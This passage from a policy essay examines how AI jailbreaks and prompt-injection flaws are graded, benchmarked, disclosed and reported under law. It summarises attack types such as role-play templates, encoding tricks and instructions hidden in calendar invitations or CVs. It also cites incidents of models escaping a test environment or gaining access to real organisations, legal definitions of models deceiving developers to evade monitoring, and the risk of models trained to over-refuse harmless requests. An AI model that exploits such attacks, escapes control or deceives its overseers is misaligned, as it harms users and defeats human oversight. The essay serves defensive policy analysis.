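A published prompt also takes little skill to reuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes rating jailbreaks partly by how many people can obtain or reproduce them. At the low end, only one sophisticated team can do so. Near the top, someone has published the technique, and at the very top, someone has published the prompt itself. The distinction matters because a developer can learn a lot from a description of the technique, while an attacker still has to turn it into a prompt that works. This difference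 will shrink if attackers can get another model to write the prompt.

Publishing a flaw is in one respect safer for a hosted model than for ordinary software. Saini's *Security and Vendor response* reports that companies selling early access to software fixes argue that attackers can derive a working exploit from a published patch within hours. People who haven't installed the patch are then in danger. A developer that repairs a hosted model can protect all its users at once, and outsiders have no patch to study. If the repair holds and the attack doesn't work elsewhere, publishing the details afterwards should do little harm.

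### Grades without the details

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that develops benchmarks, publishes some of its jailbreak results and withholds the rest. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard. They first ran a larger public set of requests on 12 systems and kept those that most systems handled safely but at least two did not. Two people then picked the requests that were clearest and easiest to adapt.

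Each model received every request in plain form and again in versions disguised by known jailbreak techniques. Automated judges scored whether a response treated the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gave practical help, and a top score on either normally counted as unsafe. The "resilience gap" is the increase in the share of unsafe responses when the requests are disguised, in percentage points. These are some of the pooled results:

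| Hazard | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The models refused plain requests about violence and weapons most reliably, but those refusals also weakened most under attack. Role-play and ready-made templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for attacks that mainly altered spelling or encoding. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Those models may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or given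 disguised answers that the judges couldn't read.

On an earlier version of the benchmark, safety scores fell by an average of 19.81 points across 39 text models, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. The smaller drop in version 1.0 isn't evidence that models have improved, because the models, requests, attacks and judges all changed.

Maple and colleagues publish each model's overall grade and resilience gap, but not its results for each hazard or type of attack. They also keep the exact attacks secret, partly so that developers can't train their models to pass the test. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions.

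Because a published result can't be taken back, Maple and colleagues judged each release by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They don't expect ever to publish anything more detailed than pooled figures for indiscriminate weapons. They hope to publish each model's results for child sexual exploitation later, because experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse. For now, they have withheld every model's results for individual hazards, because a member organisation suggested that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, and they can't yet calculate adequate ones.

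For most hazards, then, the immediate reason is accuracy. On a set of responses that people had labelled, the judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because even a perfectly safe model would then appear unsafe in 37.9% of its responses, far above the pooled rates in the table. The labelled responses were presumably harder to judge than most, so we don't know the error rate for any particular model and hazard.

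The samples are small too. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe responses out of 192. Each model received only 24 plain requests per hazard, and one that handled all of them safely could still have a true failure rate of up to about 12% on similar requests. Publicly ranking models on such small samples would probably mislead buyers more than it would help attackers.

Outsiders still have to trust the people who decide what to withhold. Members of the working group received the draft results of MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* before publication. The paper lists Google and OpenAI, which together made three of the eight models tested, as participants. Developers received 14 days' notice, but could block publication of their results only if a licence forbade benchmarking, and none did.

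### Naming the weakest models

FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Adam Gleave runs, was less cautious. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports results for four named models on harmful requests about weapons and hacking. The testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks per model. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons.

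They found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200, but the test covered only combinations of known techniques. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got hacking help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

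The leaderboard shows how much the value of publication depends on what defenders do with it. All the basic techniques were already public, and two developers had defended their models against the combinations that FAR.AI tried. The other two had not, so the same public knowledge still helped anyone attacking their models. Naming those models shows attackers which ones to target, though anyone willing to spend $58 could have found out. Customers probably learn more from the names than a determined attacker would, and publishing them gives their developers a reason to catch up.

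Gray Swan (2026) launched another public tracker on 1 December, with 17 benchmarks and results that anyone may reuse with credit. One benchmark covers indirect prompt injection, which MLCommons' single-prompt test leaves out, so this benchmark would be more relevant to the company with the email assistant. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control. It also sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks, and has published a conflict-of-interest policy.

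### Which flaws should developers hear about first?

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorts flaws into two groups before deciding whom to tell. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, a reproducible flaw is a "security vulnerability" if it meets three conditions:

- it is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable;
- malicious people could use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and would gain meaningful help from it;
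- a specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

This group includes ordinary security flaws and a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. The two can agree on a longer delay if the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. If the flaw may affect other companies' systems, Transluce may warn those companies too.

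Most other problems count as "behavioural flaws", including flattery, deception, bad responses to people in distress, and hate speech. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it while publication is delayed, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. News that a chatbot encourages delusions, for example, may help people choose a safer product and is of little use to criminals.

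The calendar flaw in the invented email assistant would count as a security vulnerability, so the company would hear about it first. Confusing the two Annas would count as a behavioural flaw, because nobody exploits it.

Read literally, the third condition can exclude the worst jailbreaks from the definition, although the policy lists universal jailbreaks as an example. A method that unlocks help with biological weapons, for instance, may have no feasible fix, particularly in an open-weight model. An exception for dangerous information covers much of this gap by letting Transluce withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially if nobody can patch the system.

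Sixty days is usually enough to retrain a safeguard classifier, but may not be enough to retrain a large model. A developer could use the time to limit the danger, even if the underlying weakness remains.

Transluce may also hold back some attack examples to check later whether a repair works on attacks the developer hasn't seen. It may skip the advance warning for developers that have no reasonable disclosure policy with legal protection for researchers, or that have repeatedly retaliated against them. When a company gives Transluce privileged access, a non-disclosure agreement can override the normal practice, so the evaluators with the best access may be the least free to publish.

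Transluce designed the policy to satisfy AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. A developer can then read the evaluator's rules before a test begins, and outsiders can later check whether the evaluator followed them. Evaluators could presumably meet the requirement with different time limits, so how soon a jailbreak becomes public might depend on which organisation finds it.

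### What companies tell one another

Companies can also tell each other about flaws privately. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is meant to help its members exchange jailbreak data and good ways to reduce the danger, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They want developers to do this regularly, for example by sharing datasets that others can use to strengthen their safeguards. They compare this to sharing crash data from self-driving cars. They also want figures on how much members use the agreement, since outsiders can't tell whether a warning has ever led to a fix.

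The Forum has been more open about how to rate jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the Forum's draft scale, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026. The scale scores hacking jailbreaks from zero to three on each of four points, which are much the same as those in the scale Anthropic drafted with other companies. With a common scale, one company could warn others that a jailbreak was critical before deciding how much of the method to share. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

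Competition gives companies reasons not to share the attacks they find. A developer that shares an attack helps rivals improve their safeguards and may reveal something about how its own safeguards work. Customers might also learn that its model failed. But a company can't easily protect itself from the effects of a rival's failure. After the government intervened over Fable 5, every developer had some reason to fear that another company's jailbreak would lead to restrictions on its own models.

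Liability can make even private sharing risky. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could later help someone prove negligence. When one company warns another, both have a record of the flaw, so the sender can't deny knowing about it and the recipient would struggle to justify doing nothing. Courts could reverse this incentive if they also treated a company's failure to ask for warnings as negligence.

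Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, but sharing an attack and its repair is very different from fixing prices. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It's less clear how far that statement covers a jailbreak for chemical weapons. Companies would probably take a greater legal risk if they also agreed to delay their launches, or kept warnings from a smaller rival to make its product look unsafe.

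### Who can see the register?

These examples suggest four levels of access for a shared register:

| Access | Who gains most | Who is left out or exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Public at once | Customers and small developers, who can act immediately | Users of models that nobody has repaired yet |
| Public after a delay | Developers, who get time for repairs, and eventually everyone else | Customers who could have protected themselves during the delay |
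| Tiered | Approved developers and testers, who see the full attack | Small companies and independent researchers who can't pay or pass the checks |
| Closed | Member companies | Customers, non-members, and anyone who wants to check the members' claims |

Mozilla's 0DIN programme already has paid tiers, and Mozilla promotes the managed edition of its scanner as a way to learn about new techniques before they become public. Subscriptions help pay for the research, but companies that can't afford one face the same danger from an attack. Saini makes a similar complaint about open-source software, where private schemes increasingly deliver fixes to paying subscribers or approved members first. A shared register could instead grant access by need, so the email company would get a warning if it showed that its product used the affected model.

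CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other developers' models and authorise public disclosure. Government staff could keep dangerous details secret and would have no product to protect. However, the NSA also uses software flaws for spying, so some researchers might not trust it to decide when to publish one, and foreign developers might not hear about flaws in time.

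Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse that would warn all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish, with credit and a developer-funded bounty. It would also publish the frequency and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long repairs took. This would combine a delay with tiers, and give the public much more information than a closed exchange does.

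The best level of access depends on what readers could do with the information. Customers can't repair a weapons jailbreak, so they gain little from seeing the prompt, though they have good reason to know that a model is vulnerable. Customers of the email assistant could switch off unattended sending as soon as they heard about the calendar flaw, but telling them that calendar invitations can carry instructions also tells attackers most of what they need. The company should probably keep quiet for the few days it takes to release a repair, unless someone is already exploiting the flaw, in which case silence mainly protects the attackers.

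### Evidence that would decide it

Nobody seems to have repeated Arora's study for AI. A study of AI would need the dates on which each flaw was reported to its developer, repaired and published. Researchers could then check whether publication speeds up repairs to models as it did for software. They would also have to measure how well each repair worked, since a company under pressure might block one prompt and declare the flaw fixed.

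A coordinator could estimate how long flaws stay secret by counting independent reports of the same flaw. If it received reports of 200 flaws and other people reported 30 of them within 60 days, the rediscovery rate would be 15%. The true risk of rediscovery would probably be higher, because criminals don't report the flaws they find. A high rate would favour short embargoes, and a very low one would make it safer to wait for a good repair.

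Developers could also search their records for successful uses of a technique before and after its publication, including uses by people who adapted it rather than copying the published prompt. If use rose sharply only after someone published a working prompt, that would favour publishing descriptions and restricting the prompts. If use rose just as much after a description alone, withholding the prompt would offer little protection. Developers whose models take longer to fix would have to take part, because attackers may target those models next.

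For flaws of moderate severity, a coordinator could randomly assign a publication delay of 30 or 90 days and compare the number of successful attacks over the following year. This would be reckless with a weapons jailbreak. Leaks from a tiered register are easier to study. The coordinator could give each recipient a slightly different version of an attack, so that a copy found online could be traced to its recipient.

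FAR.AI could now test the effect of naming models by rerunning the same kinds of attack on later versions of Grok and Gemini and checking whether jailbreaks had become harder to find. To separate the effect of publicity from ordinary progress, it would also need to test models that had equally weak safeguards in July but whose results it had kept private. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the simplest evidence by publishing how many warnings its members have exchanged and how many led another company to fix its model.

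## Should testing and reporting be required by law?

No law requires the Frontier Model Forum to publish those figures. A developer that finds a universal jailbreak in its own model can usually keep it secret, even if it suspects the same method works on competitors' models. Lawmakers could require testing, reporting or both, and the case for requiring reporting is stronger.

Voluntary measures are quicker to set up than legal requirements. Within three weeks of losing Fable 5 to export controls, Anthropic was working with other companies to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks used for hacking. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires yearly audits, but they don't begin until 2028. A company can also change its tests the same week attackers change their methods. A test written into law might stay the same for years, and developers could train their models to pass it.

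No one has a test that is ready to be written into law. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is one of the most careful attempts, but version 1.0 leaves out long conversations, images and agents that use tools. Maple and colleagues ran 12 kinds of attack and had to drop one from the results because of a limitation in their automated judges. For version 1.1, they plan to change how they choose models, label responses and select attacks. They also warn that a developer may train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests, and that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". A legal pass mark could reward developers for training models this way.

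One argument for a legal duty to report is that developers have too little incentive to do it voluntarily. Suppose that reporting a flaw costs a developer $100,000 in staff time and lost sales, and saves five other companies $50,000 each. The report produces a net gain of $150,000, but the developer loses $100,000. It also looks less safe than a competitor that reports nothing. Requiring every developer to report would remove that disadvantage.

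Voluntary results are also hard to compare, because each company chooses how many attempts to allow and which figures to publish. A law could let testers choose their attacks and still require every developer to state the number of attempts and how much access and time the testers had. That would answer much of the objection to fixed methods, since those facts remain useful when new attacks appear. Only a body that receives reports from every developer can notice when several of them have the same flaw.

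A duty to report could discourage testing, though, because a developer that doesn't look for flaws has none to report. The law would therefore need at least a loose duty to test as well.

Such duties have precedents in ordinary software. Spring and Bawa cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986. The fault was a race condition, which, like many jailbreaks, was intermittent and hard to reproduce. The US Food and Drug Administration approves medical devices before sale, including those that run on software, and has updated its process since those deaths. Spring and Bawa use the case to argue that AI testing belongs within ordinary software testing. The case also suggests that a regulator can demand evidence of safety without a perfect test, though a radiotherapy machine has a much narrower purpose than a chatbot.

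### What the rules require

Of the rules below, only Article 55 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 legally bind developers in December 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Red-teaming | Reports of incidents | Reports of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Yes, without undue delay | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, though other articles require testing | Yes, within 15 days at most | No |
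| California, SB 53 | Only what the developer has promised | Yes, within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Only what the developer has promised | Yes, within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Only what the developer has promised, with a yearly audit | Yes, within 72 hours | No |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Outside assessment, with no set method | No | No |

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must conduct and document adversarial testing, and tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents. An incident is serious only if it leads to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of fundamental rights, so a jailbreak that nobody has misused doesn't qualify.

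Bieringer and colleagues object that the Act describes incidents by the harm they cause and not by their security-related origins. They find the same gap in the OECD's reporting format, on which draft standards build. None of its 29 fields covers the attacker or their ability to exploit a weakness. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with Article 55, partly fills the gap. It sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and has companies analyse the root cause, including any way around their safeguards. But companies send that analysis to the AI Office after the damage has occurred, rather than warning other developers beforehand.

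Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, within ten days if someone has died. The recruiter whose model approved a candidate because of a hidden line in a CV would be using such a system. But interviewing an unqualified candidate would be unlikely to count as a serious incident, so the provider would not have to report the flaw. Article 73 has little effect for now because the main rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

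Article 53 of the Act may help the small company with the email assistant more. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them a good understanding of the models' capabilities and limitations. A known weakness to prompt injection is surely a limitation, but the Act's list of what developers must supply doesn't mention vulnerabilities.

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside testers. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version called this a "light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards. How much red-teaming a developer must do therefore depends on what its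 framework promises.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy most of California's definitions. Both states require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, while California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws let developers follow federal reporting rules instead if those rules are at least as strict.

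According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026. The engrossed bill, an earlier version, requires the auditor to check whether the developer complies with the section on frameworks and transparency, but not to attack the model. It also bars an auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, a condition that some of the embedded evaluators might struggle to meet.

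### What counts as an incident

The three state laws list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

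A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The fourth kind of incident excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This is sensible, because developers might avoid such tests if they had to tell the state each time one elicited deception. But it also means that if a red team finds in such a test that a model will deceive, the company need not report it.

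Under these definitions, neither the jailbreak that works on three companies' models nor the calendar attack on the email assistant is reportable. Even the break-ins of 2026 may fall outside them. When Anthropic's models gained access to three real organisations, nobody was hurt, and Anthropic's account doesn't describe the models as deceiving the company. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, but it is debatable whether exploiting a software flaw amounts to "deceptive techniques" against the developer.

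The states also keep the incident reports they receive largely confidential. Officials can pass them to other parts of government, but the laws don't set up a channel for warning other developers. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. A company that builds on a model can't tell from these totals whether that model is affected. Members of the public can report incidents too, though officials don't have to review them.

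New York's law may be the easiest to extend. According to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, and large developers pay the office's costs proportionately. It is uncertain whether the office could use this power to require vulnerability reports, but even if it can't, lawmakers could fund a shared register the same way. Large developers that fail to report an incident face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

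A law can require companies to report some vulnerabilities without making them report every bug. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products that contain software, requires manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability. An equivalent for AI could cover universal jailbreaks that are in use, and perhaps severe jailbreaks that work on several developers' models. Regulators would first need to define when two prompts exploit the same flaw, or developers could be fined over honest disagreements about how to count flaws.

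### The federal approach

President Trump chose a voluntary agreement, which the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the accord, in which each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator repeats the check, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports. The companies also agree to fix any problems they identify. None of the four commitments involves reporting a flaw to the government, customers or another developer.

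Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company could therefore pass a different test. The signatories plan to meet to set standards, which might eventually make their audits comparable. According to The Western Journal, they also accept that it might one day be sensible for lawmakers to make the four commitments binding.

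An earlier executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), created a voluntary route for government testing. Developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. The order states that its section on these models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

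Confidential testing can keep dangerous details from attackers, but the government kept the terms of the programme confidential too. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish them. Unless the terms are public, outsiders can't judge what the testing covers or what happens when it reveals a flaw.

Federal policy may still change. A new "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The deadline would be around the start of February 2027.

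### Official attempts at shared infrastructure

Governments can also set up reporting centres without requiring anyone to use them. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Banks and other industries have had similar centres for years. The White House expected to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, so the centre should have opened by about July 2026.

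The status of the AI-ISAC remains unclear. The June 2026 order doesn't mention it. The order does call for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which is apparently the origin of Gold Eagle, but it contains nothing about jailbreaks or other flaws in models.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, from January 2025, comes closer. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities with CISA and its partners. This helps people who already work with CISA exchange warnings, but it doesn't create a public list that a buyer could search. Spring and Bawa write that CISA's red-teaming services also include AI systems, and that partners had begun asking the agency for penetration tests of language models.

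Two bills from 2024 would have come closer to doing that. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, from Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have updated the US National Vulnerability Database and the CVE programme to cover AI vulnerabilities, and set up a public database of voluntarily reported AI incidents. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a House bill, would also have added AI vulnerabilities to the national database. Congress passed neither before its session ended in January 2025. Both bills would have left the hardest question, which model behaviours count as vulnerabilities, to the agencies and experts who are still debating it.

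International standards might make a legal duty to test more practical. ISO and IEC, which write technical standards, are working on ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for assessing generative AI systems that answer text prompts with text. Laws can refer to a standard and leave specialists to revise it, so legislators don't have to choose which attacks to test. Article 55 already does this by requiring evaluations to follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. A standard for text prompts and replies would still leave out much of what can go wrong when an agent reads a stranger's email and acts on it.

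### Legal protection for outside testers

A law that makes developers report flaws won't help much if outsiders are afraid to look for them. A good-faith tester has to send many of the same requests as an attacker, and a developer's monitoring software may not distinguish the two. Midjourney, an image generator, banned the film illustrator Reid Southen after he showed that it would reproduce scenes from well-known films. He and the scientist Gary Marcus described this in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. Midjourney also banned the new accounts he opened to continue testing.

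Testers also worry about legal action, because testing another company's system may break its terms of service and the US law against unauthorised computer access is broad. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under that law for good-faith security research. But this doesn't stop a company from suing, and it isn't obvious that checking a chatbot for racist answers counts as security research. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally, and contains no exception for researchers.

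In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to give good-faith testers a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspension. To keep attackers from posing as researchers, universities or nonprofits could vet applicants, or an independent body could hear appeals from people who had lost their accounts. Some developers already protected conventional security research from legal action, but often didn't cover research into jailbreaks and other harmful behaviour.

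Developers have since adopted parts of this, most broadly through the EU's Code of Practice. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent evaluators who test their models after release, if the evaluators avoid serious harm and follow the company's disclosure procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed the chapter containing this promise, and Meta refused to sign. The promise covers evaluators whom the company has accepted, so it doesn't protect outsiders who find a jailbreak on their own.

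*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills, four of them now law, from seven US states. None makes researchers liable for anything, but they also lack a safe harbour for authorised security work that uses an advanced model. The study covers only people who use AI to test other systems, and a safe harbour for them wouldn't necessarily protect people who test the AI itself.

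Disclose.io describes an indirect danger, which it presents as an inference. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the target system. Developers were refusing such requests before any of the bills existed. Connecticut's law handles this problem best because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, which excludes authorised tests. A developer can still treat such a test as misuse and block the user.

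A statutory safe harbour for testing models would need to protect researchers from account bans as well as lawsuits. It would also need to define good faith narrowly enough to exclude someone who extracted instructions for a weapon and posted them online. Companies could adopt such terms themselves now, but a researcher whose jailbreak works on three companies' models would then need a promise from each, and the company with the most to hide could refuse.
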